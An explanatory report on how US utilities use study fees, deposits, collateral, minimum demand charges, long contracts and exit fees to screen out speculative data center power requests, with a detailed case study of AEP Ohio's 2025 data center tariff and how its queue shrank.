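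Doubtful requests can contribute to both mistakes at once. New Jersey's investigation found that uncertainty about data center load discourages investment in new supply. A power plant has to earn money for decades, so investors will hesitate to build one for customers who may not exist. The same uncertain load also raises the capacity price, so customers pay more without getting many new plants.

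Developers of real data centers also lose out when the grid isn't ready. McGeady, Majkut and colleagues (2025), at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, cite data showing that more than 80 GW of US data center capacity could come online by 2030. They call the power sector's ability to supply it the biggest risk to that forecast. Developers who can't wait are planning their own gas plants. If companies build and run all the gas plants announced beside US data centers, they would add emissions equal to 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). Pomerantz notes that Amazon is developing a 7.6 GW off-grid site in West Texas, but that many such projects are speculative too. A data center that leaves the grid for good also pays nothing toward the shared network.

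Where demand is growing, building too early often costs less than building too late, because later customers can use the spare equipment. In the $500 million example, a data center that arrives three years late costs each of the other customers nearly $180, after which its payments start to cover the cost of the equipment. A missing transmission line can delay every project in an area for five years or more. Building early is riskier when only one customer can use the equipment, so a utility has the most reason to ask for money first in those cases.

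### The 191 GW at risk after the midterm elections

Even a well-funded project can lose its permits. In November 2026, candidates who had campaigned against data centers won races across the country (DCD, *Anti-data center candidates claim victory across the US in 2026 Midterm Elections*, 2026). Two weeks later, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that the results created new risk for 191 GW of planned data center capacity, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, 2026).

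Developers may not cancel all of the 191 GW at risk, and some of it was probably never going to be built. James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, said that month that large-load queues had been "overstated across the country and especially in ERCOT" because of speculation (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). The estimate is best read as a warning about plans that utilities and power companies have made on the assumption that these data centers will open. By the middle of 2026, companies had 156.9 GW of new fossil-fuel plants in planning or early construction, nearly all of them gas-fired, and S&P Global attributes the expansion mainly to expected data center demand.

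If the data centers don't come, different people would bear the loss in each of Orennia's three states. Georgia Power owns power plants as well as wires, so its customers could have to pay for an unneeded plant that regulators had approved. In most of Texas, private companies build power plants at their own risk, so their investors would lose money on the plants, while customers across ERCOT would share the cost of unneeded transmission lines. Ohio's utilities mainly own wires, but their customers buy capacity through PJM and have already paid more because of the forecast.

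The bill also depends on when the project fails. If a utility cancels a substation before ordering the equipment, its shareholders miss a return and customers owe almost nothing, but once the substation is built, the $60 million a year in the example falls due. The credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned in July that new taxes, restrictions and moratoriums could weaken the credit quality of data center projects, which would make it harder for a utility to collect from a developer just when a project fails. A utility can't learn how a county will vote two years later by checking a developer's land and finances, but collateral it already holds would still cover part of the bill.

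## What must a developer prove, deposit and promise?

Utilities ask developers for documents and modest fees when a project first applies, for larger sums before ordering equipment, and for years of guaranteed payments when the customer signs an electric service agreement. Most use only some of the possible requirements. *The state of large load rate design*, a review by CoBank, a bank that lends to rural cooperatives, counted the terms in the 77 filings in SEPA's database in March 2026. Of these, 44 required extra collateral, 33 set a numeric minimum bill, and about 40% explicitly made the customer pay for studies.

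Berkeley Lab and Brattle found higher shares than SEPA did. According to Utility Dive's summary of their brief, collateral and minimum billing each appear in more than two-thirds of large-load tariffs. The brief is probably the better guide to what a new data center will face, because SEPA's count includes clean-energy tariffs.

### Land, other applications and the study fee

Site control means that the developer can document that it owns the land, leases it or holds an option to buy it. Requiring these documents screens out applicants who have no right to use the land, but it does little against land speculators, who already control theirs. An option gives the developer the right to buy the land at an agreed price before a certain date. It usually costs a small part of that price, so a developer can control four sites without buying any of them.

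A utility can make the test harder by asking for an option that lasts until the power is due, on a parcel that is big enough and has the right zoning. The utility holds no money at this point. The option fee goes to the landowner, who normally keeps it if the developer withdraws.

Site control can also get a project connected faster. The Virginia State Corporation Commission (2025), which regulates Dominion, told the company to file its large-load queue process for review by February 2026. It encouraged Dominion to consider faster connections for projects that meet readiness criteria, such as site readiness.

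Questions about duplicate requests involve no money, so there is nothing to refund. A developer can evade the questions by applying through separate companies, which many honest applicants also use. For example, Google contracts with Indiana Michigan Power through a special purpose entity, a company that exists for one project, according to the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026). To get useful answers, a utility therefore also has to ask about the applicant's parent and affiliates, and it needs a penalty for false answers.

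The study fee tests whether the developer will at least pay for the engineers' time. CoBank found that utilities rarely state a fixed amount and usually bill the actual cost, though AEP Ohio has set fees of up to $100,000. Grant Public Utility District in Washington State has proposed new application fees with a "true-up," according to Brattle Group's *Large Loads Interconnection Tariff Designs and State Actions* (2025). A true-up normally means the customer later pays, or gets back, the difference between the estimate and the final cost.

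A study fee is hard to avoid, but it is small compared with the value of a site with power. A $100,000 fee for a 500 MW project is $200 per megawatt. A land speculator can also recover the fee by selling the finished study with the land.

### Finance or a tenant

Land and a study don't show who will pay for the building. A developer can show that with audited accounts, a credit rating, a lender's commitment or a signed lease from a tenant. A lease is the best evidence that somebody wants the data center, but many tenants won't sign until the developer has power.

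A letter of intent is weak evidence that a project has a tenant, because it usually doesn't oblige the tenant to lease anything. A hyperscaler can give one to every developer competing for its lease, so each developer's power request will look as if it has a customer.

Some utilities use a company's finances to decide how much security it must provide. In Virginia, a customer with strong credit can reduce its collateral by up to 70%. But if the applicant is a special purpose entity with no assets, its parent's credit rating gives the utility little protection unless the parent signs a guarantee.

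### When does a deposit keep a speculator out?

A deposit is cash that the utility can keep if the developer gives up. If the project goes ahead, the utility usually returns the money or credits it against later bills. The deposit tests how likely the developer thinks the project is to go ahead.

Let p be the chance that the developer completes the project, V the value of success, C the fee it pays either way, and D the deposit it loses on failure. Filing a request pays if

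p × V − C − (1 − p) × D > 0

The largest deposit worth risking is therefore (p × V − C) ÷ (1 − p). With illustrative values of V = $20 million and C = $0.1 million, it rises steeply with the chance of completion:

| Chance of completion | Largest deposit worth risking |
|---|---|
| 5% | about $0.95 million |
| 20% | about $4.9 million |
| 50% | $19.8 million |
| 80% | $79.5 million |

Any deposit between $0.95 million and $79.5 million deters the project with a 5% chance of completion but not the one with an 80% chance. The utility doesn't need to know which project is which, because the developer decides whether to file and knows more about its own land, lenders and tenants. With no deposit, filing is profitable for any project with more than a 0.5% chance of completion. A $5 million deposit raises that threshold to about 20%.

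The separation depends on the developer losing the money. If the utility refunds the deposit to anyone who withdraws, D is zero, and the developer loses only what it costs to tie up the cash. At 10% a year, with the deposit held for one year, the deposit would have to be about $9 million to deter the 5% project. A common compromise is to refund the deposit until a certain date, such as the end of the study. This gives developers a reason to leave before that date, but it does little to stop them from filing.

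Some speculators also stand to gain more than others. If success is worth $100 million, a speculator with a 5% chance of success will still file with a deposit of up to about $5.2 million. Larger sites are usually worth more, which is a good reason to set deposits per megawatt.

A serious developer, by contrast, may be unable to raise the deposit. Suppose a project has an 80% chance of completion, but its developer can raise only $3 million before it signs a tenant. A $5 million deposit keeps the developer out, even though filing would be worth $14.9 million to it on average. A lender that knew the odds would put up the difference, but lenders can't judge the odds any better than the utility can.

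Adam Robinson, an analyst at the energy research firm Enverus, told pv magazine USA that developers who left AEP Ohio's queue probably couldn't afford the collateral, and so probably couldn't have afforded a data center either. But some may have had the money and decided the project's chances were too low to risk it. Others may have been unable to raise money at that stage but able to raise far more once they had a tenant.

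The formula also depends on the developer's own estimate of its chance of success. An inexperienced company that thinks its chance is 50% when it is really 5% would risk up to $19.8 million. The deposit won't keep this company out, but it gives the utility some money when the project fails.

Duplicate requests need a separate calculation. In the earlier example, going from two applications to four raised the chance of getting power in time from 64% to 87%. At V = $20 million, that increase is worth about $4.6 million. If the developer loses its deposit at every site it doesn't use, the two extra applications are no longer worthwhile once the deposit exceeds about $2.5 million per site. A hyperscaler may value an earlier opening at far more than $20 million, in which case it would keep all four applications.

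Utilities can reduce some of these problems by asking for money in stages. A small first payment lets a developer with few resources find out whether power is available at the site. A larger payment is due after the study, when both sides know more about the cost and date of connection. Weak projects can still use engineers' time at the first stage, but fewer will last until the utility orders a transformer.

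### Collateral and payments for equipment

When a customer signs an electric service agreement, the utility is about to spend much more than a study costs. It therefore requires collateral, which shows whether someone with money will cover the customer's obligations. The collateral can be cash, a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay), a surety bond or a guarantee from the parent company. The utility can draw on the collateral only if the customer fails to pay what it owes.

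Dominion's new terms require customers to post $1.5 million per megawatt, or $150 million for a 100 MW data center. Good credit can reduce that to as little as $45 million. The Virginia State Corporation Commission approved releasing one-fourteenth of the requirement in each year of the 14-year contract, so a customer that posted the full $150 million would get back about $10.7 million a year. Dominion must also pay interest on any cash it holds.

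The customer's actual cost depends on the form of the collateral. If a bank charges 2% a year for a letter of credit, $150 million of security costs $3 million in the first year. A guarantee from a rich parent company may cost almost nothing. Reducing the collateral for companies with strong credit makes sense if the goal is to protect against unpaid bills, because those companies are less likely to default. But it also makes duplicate requests cheapest for the companies that can afford to file the most.

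A customer can weaken collateral by offering a guarantee from an affiliate with few assets, or by signing the contract and posting the money late. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *In the Matter of an Order Approving Utility Articles* (2026) approved a deadline of ten business days after signing for Indiana Michigan Power's large customers to provide the collateral. A guarantor's finances can also get worse during the contract, so some tariffs let the utility ask for more security later.

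CoBank reports that Michigan's regulator set a default collateral requirement for Consumers Energy equal to half of the customer's exit fee, declining over the contract. If a customer went bankrupt, the utility would have ready access to only half of the fee and would have to claim the rest alongside other creditors.

Some utilities avoid part of this risk by making the customer pay for equipment before they build it, through what the industry calls a contribution in aid of construction. Because the utility spends this money, it may have none to return. The New York Municipal Power Agency offers refunds over ten years. Each year, the customer gets back either one-tenth of its contribution or the amount the utility earned from it that year, excluding charges for the power itself, whichever is less. On a $20 million contribution, the most a customer could get back in a year is $2 million. A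 customer that brought in $1.5 million of eligible revenue would get that amount, and one that had closed would get nothing. CoBank says such refunds are uncommon for large-load substations.

### Construction milestones and the load ramp

Utilities use construction milestones to test whether a project is progressing, because a developer with land, a rich parent company and a signed contract can still stop work. The milestones are dates by which the developer must get its permits, order equipment or pour foundations. If the developer misses one, the utility may be able to offer the capacity to the next customer and keep part of the deposit.

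A developer can get around a milestone by doing the least work that counts, such as clearing and grading a field. A milestone that requires spending a certain sum is harder to fake. Utilities also have to allow some extensions, since a county may be slow to issue a permit or the utility may be late with its own substation. Evergy has proposed a connection timeline for its Missouri customers, from a project's first assessment to its final connection, according to Brattle Group.

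Once the power is on, the load ramp shows whether the customer is filling the building as planned. Dominion's customers can take up to four years to reach their contracted demand and must add at least 20% of it each year, or 20 MW for a 100 MW contract. The ramp requires no separate deposit, but it affects customers financially through the minimum bill.

PPL Electric Utilities in Pennsylvania charges a customer for at least 80% of the load in its ramp schedule until the customer has covered the cost of the upgrades built for it. If the schedule calls for 40 MW in the second year and the data center draws 10 MW, it pays for 32 MW. If a tariff applies the full minimum from the first day, a customer growing on schedule still pays for capacity it cannot use yet. The energy consultancy E3 (2026) warns that minimum demand terms can make the ramp period expensive.

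A developer can protect itself by scheduling very little load in the early years and most of it at the end. Dominion's 20% rule limits this. Tri-State, which supplies electricity to cooperatives in the West, is stricter. Its customers' load projections have to stay within 5% for each of the next three years, and a significant miss has financial consequences. This discourages developers from overstating their size or speed, which deposits and land documents do little to discourage.

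### Contract length

A long minimum contract term tests whether the customer expects to need the power for more than a few years. The median minimum was 12 years for tariffs proposed since 2025, compared with five years for earlier ones, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the Berkeley Lab and Brattle brief. Entergy Louisiana has a five-year minimum for one of its rates, while El Paso Electric has proposed 20 years.

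Even these contracts are short compared with the life of the equipment. In the earlier $500 million example, a utility recovering its investment over 40 years would still have $325 million left to recover after 14 years. It may recover much of that if the data center stays or another customer moves in. Dominion's minimum charges continue for customers that stay after their contracts end, but customers don't have to stay.

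A customer can try to get out of a long contract by selling the project to a financially weaker company or letting a special purpose entity go bankrupt. Utilities therefore often insist on approving any transfer and checking the new owner's credit.

### The minimum demand charge

Large customers usually pay for the energy they use plus a demand charge, a monthly price for each kilowatt of their highest use. With a minimum demand charge, they pay for a fixed share of the contracted power even if they use less.

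Suppose a data center has contracted for 100 MW, reaches a peak of 40 MW, and pays an illustrative $10 per kilowatt a month. Without a minimum, its demand charge is

40,000 kW × $10 = $400,000 a month

With a minimum of 85%, it is

85,000 kW × $10 = $850,000 a month

A data center that reaches 90 MW would pay $900,000 under either rule. So the minimum adds no cost for a customer that uses about as much power as it said it would. The customer doesn't get the payment back when its use rises later.

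The illustrative price is close to the $10.194 per kilowatt a month that Indiana Michigan Power (2025) charged industrial customers connected at transmission voltage, under the tariff that took effect in February 2025. The tariff also set a minimum for the whole bill of $14.70 a month per kilowatt of billing demand. For large loads, the billing demand is at least 80% of the contracted capacity, so a customer with a 100 MW contract and an empty building would owe at least $1.18 million a month, before other charges.

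The minimum payment requirement discourages oversized requests most directly. The developer described earlier expects to use 350 MW but asks for 500 MW so that it can expand. With an 85% minimum, it must pay for 425 MW. At $10 per kilowatt a month, the 75 MW it doesn't use costs $9 million a year.

Dominion softens that penalty by letting a customer cut its contracted capacity by up to 20% at no cost, with 36 months' notice. The developer could go from 500 MW to 400 MW, which would lower the minimum to 340 MW, less than it uses. If it gave notice on the day it reached full service, keeping the extra capacity in reserve would cost it about $27 million. That may be a fair price for an option to expand, but the utility has to plan for 500 MW in the meantime.

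A customer could also contract for less power than it needs and then exceed the limit. The Chelan County utility in Washington State charges a daily fee for this, according to NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariff Presentation* (2025). The utility also requires a security deposit of three times the highest monthly bill. The deposit covers a few months of unpaid power, but it might cover little of the cost of an unused substation.

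Minimums don't always apply to the whole bill. Dominion's new terms set the minimum at 85% of contracted demand for transmission and distribution, and 60% for generation. If transmission and distribution made up $4 of the $10 in the example and generation made up $6, the data center with a 40 MW peak would owe $700,000. The generation minimum excludes what Dominion pays for capacity in PJM, so customers don't have to pay for one of the costs that has risen most on demand they don't use. The generation minimum also covers most new customers that buy their electricity from a competing supplier. Otherwise, a data center could avoid the minimum by switching suppliers after Dominion had planned power plants to serve it.

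### The exit fee

An exit fee makes the other promises harder to abandon. In Virginia, a Dominion customer that closes or defaults during the contract owes the minimum charges for all remaining years. For the 100 MW data center with the simple 85% minimum, those charges are $10.2 million a year. If it leaves after six years of a 14-year contract, it owes $81.6 million for the remaining eight.

By then, Dominion would have released six-fourteenths of the collateral. A customer that had posted the full amount would still have about $85.7 million posted, enough to cover the fee. A customer that had received the 70% reduction would have only $25.7 million posted, and the utility would have to collect the other $55.9 million from the company or its guarantor. These sums use the illustrative price and aren't an estimate of a Dominion bill.

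The utility doesn't refund an exit fee, but a customer may be able to reduce it by finding someone to take over its capacity. Dominion lets a customer give up 20% of its capacity without a fee, and another 30% if another customer agrees to take it over. While developers are waiting years for power, a replacement should be easy to find. In a slump, many data centers might want to leave at once and nobody would want their capacity, so customers would owe the largest fees when they were least able to pay.

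It is also unclear how much an exit fee would help other customers, because the Virginia State Corporation Commission did not decide how Dominion must treat the money when setting its rates. Dominion has to report the fees it receives and propose how to treat them at future reviews.

A fee that applies only after service starts can miss projects that never open. According to a digest of an early version, the Indiana General Assembly's *HB 1007* (2025) would have addressed this by making large customers reimburse at least 80% of the project costs reasonably allocable to them, even if they never took service as planned.

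### Five utilities compared

The terms differ enough that a single number, such as contract length, can be misleading. These five utilities are all outside Ohio and Texas.

| Utility | Minimum contract | Payment and exit terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion Energy Virginia, from January 2027 | 14 years, including a ramp of up to 4 | Minimum of 85% for wires and 60% for generation; $1.5 million of collateral per MW, less a credit reduction; exit fee equal to the remaining minimum charges | Virginia State Corporation Commission |
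| Indiana Michigan Power | 12 years, plus a ramp of up to 5 | Minimum of 80% of contracted capacity or of the highest demand in the past 11 months, whichever is greater; collateral due 10 business days after signing | CoBank; Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission |
| Ameren Missouri | 12 years, plus a ramp of up to 5 | Capacity cuts of up to 20% allowed; fees for larger cuts and for leaving early; 36 months' notice to end the contract at renewal | NC Clean Energy Technology Center |
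| PPL Electric Utilities, Pennsylvania | 10 years, including a ramp of up to 5 | Minimum of 80% of the load in the ramp schedule until the customer has covered the cost of upgrades; exit fee tied to the minimum load and security | CoBank |
| Kentucky Power | 20 years | Minimum of 90% of contracted or peak demand | CoBank |

The Ameren terms come from NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *DELTa Tariff Characteristics and Trends Across the US* (2026). Dominion's stated contract term is longer than Indiana Michigan Power's because it includes the ramp. A Dominion customer that uses the whole ramp commits to 10 years at full load, compared with 12 at Indiana Michigan Power and five at PPL.

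The Indiana terms replaced a two-year minimum, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana ratepayer advocates hail ‘landmark’ settlement with data centers, utility company*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the settlement alongside the state's consumer advocate and a utility watchdog group, Utility Dive reported. Their signatures are decent evidence that the largest companies can accept a 12-year commitment, but much weaker evidence that a developer without a hyperscaler's credit could.

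Customers may also try to stay below the size at which the terms apply. Dominion's terms apply to customers with at least 25 MW of demand and a load factor (average use as a share of peak use) of at least 75%. Dominion counts all the demand on a contiguous site, so splitting one campus into several accounts doesn't help. Indiana Michigan Power's terms apply at 70 MW for one site or 150 MW in total, so they also cover a company that spreads that much demand over several smaller sites.

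Virginia's new contract and collateral rules cover only customers that sign an electric service agreement on or after 1 January 2027, so developers can also avoid them by signing earlier. That gives developers, including some with weak projects, a strong reason to hurry.

Georgia leaves more to negotiation. Its regulator lets utilities require longer contracts and minimum billing from very large customers, according to *Data Centers Electricity Payments* (McWard, 2026). CoBank found that Georgia Power can also impose longer terms than those in its tariff. The utility can therefore ask for more when a project looks risky, but a developer can't tell from the published tariff what it will have to promise.

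### Rules for data centers that are already running

Utilities and grid operators also have technical rules for large loads, which address the risk that operating data centers will disrupt the grid, rather than the risk that proposed ones will never be built. In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States caused data centers drawing about 1,500 MW to drop off the grid and switch to backup power. Voltage and frequency rose because power plants were suddenly producing more than customers were using.

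*Comparative Analysis of Large Load Interconnection Requirements Across U.S. Transmission Entities* (Zahedi, Anilkumar and Zamani, 2026) compares the technical rules of eleven utilities and grid operators. It covers how each defines a large load, what data each needs, how a data center must respond to faults and shortages, how fast its demand may change, and how it affects power quality. It doesn't cover land, deposits or contract length.

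If the voltage sags to between 80% and 90% of normal, California's grid operator expects a data center to stay connected for six seconds, while ERCOT and three others expect two seconds. Six of the eleven limit how fast demand may change, at between 10 and 30 MW a minute. Under a 20 MW limit, a 100 MW data center needs at least five minutes to reach full power. This ramp is different from the one in the data center's contract, which may last five years. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) describes a technical document about steps in demand that the utility group AEP calls a "Load Ramp Schedule".

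Passing these checks is weak evidence that a project will be built, because a developer can promise the right settings for equipment it hasn't bought. Some of the paperwork can also help screen projects, since eight of the eleven ask for a build-out schedule and a detailed electrical model costs money to prepare. But only AEP and Southern Company ask what the facility will be used for.

A utility learns just as little about technical risk from proof of finance. Dhakal, Chamana and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* that two data centers with the same peak demand can affect the grid very differently, depending on their controls and the strength of the grid where they connect.

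The technical and financial rules can also start at different project sizes. Among the eleven, the technical threshold ranges from 10 MW, for some connections in the central United States, to 75 MW, and 50 MW is the most common. Dominion's technical rules started at 50 MW in the 2025 comparison, though the company could apply those rules to smaller projects. Its new financial terms start at 25 MW, so a 30 MW data center in Virginia could have to post up to $45 million in collateral without automatically falling under the technical rules for large loads.

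## What happened when AEP Ohio asked data centers to commit money?

Before AEP Ohio, the state's largest electric utility, began asking data centers to commit money, more than 50 customers had requested over 30,000 MW. By February 2026, customers had signed contracts under the new terms for 5,642 MW, or 19% of that. AEP Ohio says the terms filtered out speculative projects, while the state's manufacturers say the 30,000 MW was never a credible figure. The drop alone doesn't show which side is right, because developers with sound projects also leave queues.

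### Why AEP Ohio stopped signing up data centers

AEP Ohio owns wires but no power plants, and central Ohio has no plants under PJM's control. The area imports its power over 765-kilovolt lines, the highest voltage on the US grid. In March 2023, AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centers there while its planners studied how much more the grid could carry.

The planners' findings are in an order by the state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), which Walmart (2025) filed as an exhibit in a Florida rate case. If central Ohio's load exceeded 10,000 MW by 1,500 MW, it would overload equipment across the region, and AEP Ohio might need a new extra-high-voltage line. If the load exceeded 10,000 MW by 4,500 MW, AEP Ohio would need three 765 kV lines. Customers who had already signed were set to more than double central Ohio's load by 2030.

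During the pause, developers could still join a waiting list without signing anything. By May 2024 the list covered about 90 sites, whose combined requests were about three times the peak demand of all AEP Ohio's customers. That peak has been 8,000 to 10,500 MW in recent years, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*.

### Two rival settlements

AEP Ohio applied in May 2024 for a tariff for data centers only. The parties negotiated through September and then split. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, a Meta affiliate and the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, filed one settlement on 10 October with the energy group of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association. AEP Ohio filed another on 23 October with the commission's staff, Walmart and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state office that represents households.

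| Term | Technology companies and manufacturers | AEP Ohio, PUCO staff and consumers' counsel |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any new customer above 50 MW, if AEP Ohio proves that the site lacks transmission capacity | Data centers above 25 MW |
| Contracted power in the first year | At least 30% of the full amount | At least 50% |
| Earliest exit | After year 5 for one year's charges, or after year 7 or 9 for nothing on longer contracts | Five years after the ramp, for three years' minimum charges |
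| Study fee | $10,000 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| Proof of site control | Before signing contracts | Before the study |

The technology companies argued that any large customer can strain a transmission line, so the terms should depend on the site rather than the industry. AEP Ohio replied that data centers were driving the growth, and the coalition's own witness agreed that they accounted for much of it. AEP Ohio also warned that stricter terms for every large customer could drive away factories, which bring more jobs than data centers do.

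The two sides also disagreed about whether shorter commitments would pay for the new lines. The coalition's witness, Kevin Higgins, calculated that 6,407 MW of new data centers, each paying for at least 60% of its contracted power for eight years, would bring in $2.1 billion in present value. A new extra-high-voltage line would cost $1.2 billion over 40 years, also in present value. AEP Ohio objected that Higgins had assumed one line when the region might need three. If each cost $1.2 billion, the guaranteed payments would cover only 58% of the total. Higgins's estimate therefore supports the lighter terms only if the grid needs little new construction.

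The Ohio Consumers' Counsel says in *Quick Facts* that the technology companies' version would have moved more of the cost onto household bills. The coalition complained that the pause had weakened its members' bargaining position, which was a fair point because they needed AEP Ohio to connect them.

The five commissioners unanimously adopted AEP Ohio's settlement on 9 July 2025 with a small change to the collateral terms, minutes from PUCO (2025) show. They found that data centers bring "systematic, data center industry-wide risks" that other customers don't, in a passage quoted by EPRI, the power industry's research institute. They also told AEP Ohio to end its pause as soon as possible, PUCO (2025) announced the same day.

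### What a customer now has to promise

The tariff took effect on 23 July 2025. It applies to new data centers above 25 MW and to existing ones that expand by more than 25 MW. A company can't avoid it by dividing one site into several smaller facilities, because AEP Ohio adds their demand together. Customers who had already signed kept their old terms.

Most accounts of the tariff say that customers must pay for 85% of the power they contract for. That is the maximum. The formula in AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* starts at about 60% for a site just above 25 MW and rises with size:

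| Contracted power | Minimum billed each month | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 36.25 MW | 72.5% |
| 100 MW | 82.5 MW | 82.5% |
| 117 MW and above | 85% of the contract | 85% |

A customer pays for at least 85% of its highest demand in the past 11 months. The old tariff's minimum was 65%, according to the law firm Vorys' summary, *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*.

The contract covers a load ramp of up to four years, followed by eight more years. During a four-year ramp, the customer must contract for at least 50%, 65%, 80% and 90% of its full load in successive years. A customer that asks for 500 MW must therefore contract for at least 250 MW in the first year, and it has to pay for at least 85% of that, or 212.5 MW, even if most of the building is empty.

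The customer must also provide collateral worth half of its minimum charges over the whole contract. At the illustrative price used earlier, $10 per kilowatt a month, a 500 MW data center with a four-year ramp would owe about $553 million in minimum charges, so its collateral would be about $277 million. A customer is exempt if it is rated at least A- by S&P and A3 by Moody's and holds more than ten times the collateral in cash, or about $2.8 billion in this example. It can use a financial sponsor's strength to qualify if the sponsor co-signs the contract. A hyperscaler may well qualify, but few independent developers will.

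A customer can leave its contract once five years have passed after the ramp, but it must pay an exit fee equal to 36 months of minimum charges. Only three years of the contract remain at that point, so leaving costs as much as staying to the end. A customer can instead ask AEP Ohio to transfer up to 25% of its capacity to another data center, but both companies must state in writing that no money changed hands beyond the cost of the transfer. This makes it harder to reserve capacity and resell it for a profit.

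If AEP Ohio collects an exit fee or draws on collateral, it must propose within six months how to return the money to its other retail customers. Virginia's regulator left that question open for Dominion.

### The four steps

A developer first proves that it controls the site, specifies the location, the final load and how quickly the load will ramp up, and pays for a study. The fee is $10,000 for projects below 50 MW, $50,000 for those from 50 to 100 MW, and $100,000 for anything larger. Developers already on the central Ohio waiting list had until 8 September 2025 to do this or lose their places.

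AEP Ohio then studies the request, aiming to finish within 45 days, or 60 if the project needs regional upgrades. It sent applicants the results of the first round on 7 November, 60 days after the deadline (AEP Ohio, 2025).

The company next presents two contracts. The first, a letter of agreement, covers data centers that never open by requiring the customer to repay all construction costs if it cancels the project or delays it by more than 12 months. In the second, an electric service agreement, the customer commits to the long-term payments.

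In the last step, the customer has 60 days to sign both contracts. It then has 30 days to post collateral or prove it is exempt. A customer that misses the signing deadline must start over.

### From 30,000 MW to 5,642 MW

| Stage | Date | Sites | Power | Share of the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the waiting list | May 2024 | About 90 | Over 30,000 MW | 100% |
| Paid for a study | September 2025 | 36 | 13,023 MW | 43% |
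| Signed contracts | By February 2026 | Not reported | 5,642 MW | 19% |

AEP Ohio reported the signed total to PUCO on 12 February 2026, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks*. The company had already signed 12,219 MW of data center contracts before the tariff, which brings the total under contract to 17,861 MW. It expects these projects to come online by 2035. The total will change as the company processes requests that arrived after the September deadline.

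The 19% is approximate because the three stages cover slightly different areas. AEP Ohio set up the waiting list for central Ohio, but 3,215 MW of the requests it studied came from four sites elsewhere in its territory. If all 30,000 MW was in central Ohio, AEP Ohio studied about 33% of it and signed contracts for about 16%. Either way, more than four-fifths of the requested power has no contract.

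### Why did the other projects leave?

AEP Ohio said in a press release that "more speculative or uncertain data center projects did not sign contracts." In *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026), Zach Miller, who runs the utility's data center integration, said the rules were meant to separate real projects from "tire kickers." Speculation plausibly explains many of the withdrawals, but the evidence for this is stronger at the study stage than at the signing stage.

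Requests for about 17,000 MW dropped off the list before AEP Ohio had studied anything. To stay on the list, a developer needed a site and had to pay at most $100,000 for each study, and it could still refuse the contract afterwards. Even a developer who disliked the contract terms would probably have paid that much to learn when a promising site could get power and what the connection would cost. So most of these requests probably had no active project behind them in AEP Ohio's territory by September 2025.

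These requests were not necessarily speculative when developers made them. The pause had lasted 28 months, long enough for a developer to find power in another state. Other developers may have filed duplicate requests for data centers they then built elsewhere. Some customers were also looking for ways around the wait. The Retail Energy Supply Association, a trade group of competitive power suppliers, told PUCO that AEP Ohio had been trying to arrange on-site generation for data centers in central Ohio.

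The developers of the other 7,381 MW had passed the land test and paid for a study. In November 2025, they learned that AEP Ohio couldn't serve any of their 36 sites before about the end of 2031, and the estimate for 4,353 MW was 2033. Those dates were uncertain because the company had assumed that PJM would choose a particular new line from Indiana and had to guess when a further upgrade would follow. Developers had 60 days to commit to at least eight years of payments for power that was six years away. A company that needed a data center in 2028 had good reason to refuse, even if it could afford the payments.

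Some developers may also have refused because of the terms themselves. Aswin Prabhakar of the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Columbus, argues in the brief *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (dated 2025 but released in March 2026) that a utility should recover its fixed costs mainly from the customers least likely to leave. Households rarely move because of their electric bills, but a data center can go to another state or build its own power plant. If strict terms drive data centers away after AEP has planned new lines for them, other customers will have to pay for those lines.

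Prabhakar points to on-site gas turbines, which can start running in 12 to 18 months. Their power costs $67 to $112 per megawatt-hour, compared with $39 to $56 from a large gas plant on the grid, but a company in a hurry may accept the extra cost. The turbine option supports the delay explanation at least as well as it supports Prabhakar's complaint about the contract terms, because a developer facing a six-year wait might buy turbines whatever the tariff required.

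Indiana is a weaker example. Prabhakar cites the 80% minimum that the big technology companies accepted at Indiana Michigan Power, AEP Ohio's sister utility. But those contracts run for 12 years after the ramp, compared with eight in Ohio. Over those years, an Indiana customer commits to pay for the equivalent of 9.6 years at full contracted load, while a large Ohio customer commits to 6.8. That makes it hard to call Indiana's terms lighter, though these figures don't compare bills because prices differ. Prabhakar also doesn't identify a project that left Ohio because of the tariff.

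AEP Ohio could test these explanations with records it already has. It sorted the central Ohio projects by their place on the waiting list, offering the earlier ones power in 2031 and the later ones in 2033. Both groups faced the same prices and collateral rules. If the later group signed much less often, delay probably mattered. The earlier projects might also have been more serious, which would skew the comparison, but those just on either side of the dividing line should be fairly similar.

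The totals are only limited evidence on this. Customers in central Ohio signed for 4,842 MW, less than the 5,455 MW that AEP Ohio had offered for 2031. So customers offered that earlier date must have given up at least 613 MW, by withdrawing or reducing their requests. Outside central Ohio, where AEP Ohio also offered 2031, customers signed for 800 of 3,215 MW. That group had only four sites, so one large withdrawal could account for most of the difference.

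AEP Ohio could test whether collateral drove developers away by comparing those that had to post it with those that were exempt. It could look for relocated projects by matching the parent companies of former applicants with requests at AEP's utilities in other states, and with the customer lists that PJM now collects. Air permits for gas turbines at the abandoned sites would identify developers who chose to generate their own power. If the land option has expired and neither the developer nor its parent has started a similar project elsewhere, the request was probably speculative. Without these checks, the 24,000 MW that left the queue is an upper limit on how much speculation the tariff could have removed.

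### Was the 30,000 MW ever a forecast?

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association says AEP Ohio never substantiated the 30,000 MW and shouldn't get credit for reducing it. The association's president, Ryan Augsburger, called the number a "speculative claim to the media" that AEP never used for planning. He added that the smaller contract total had not changed what AEP was telling PJM about future demand.

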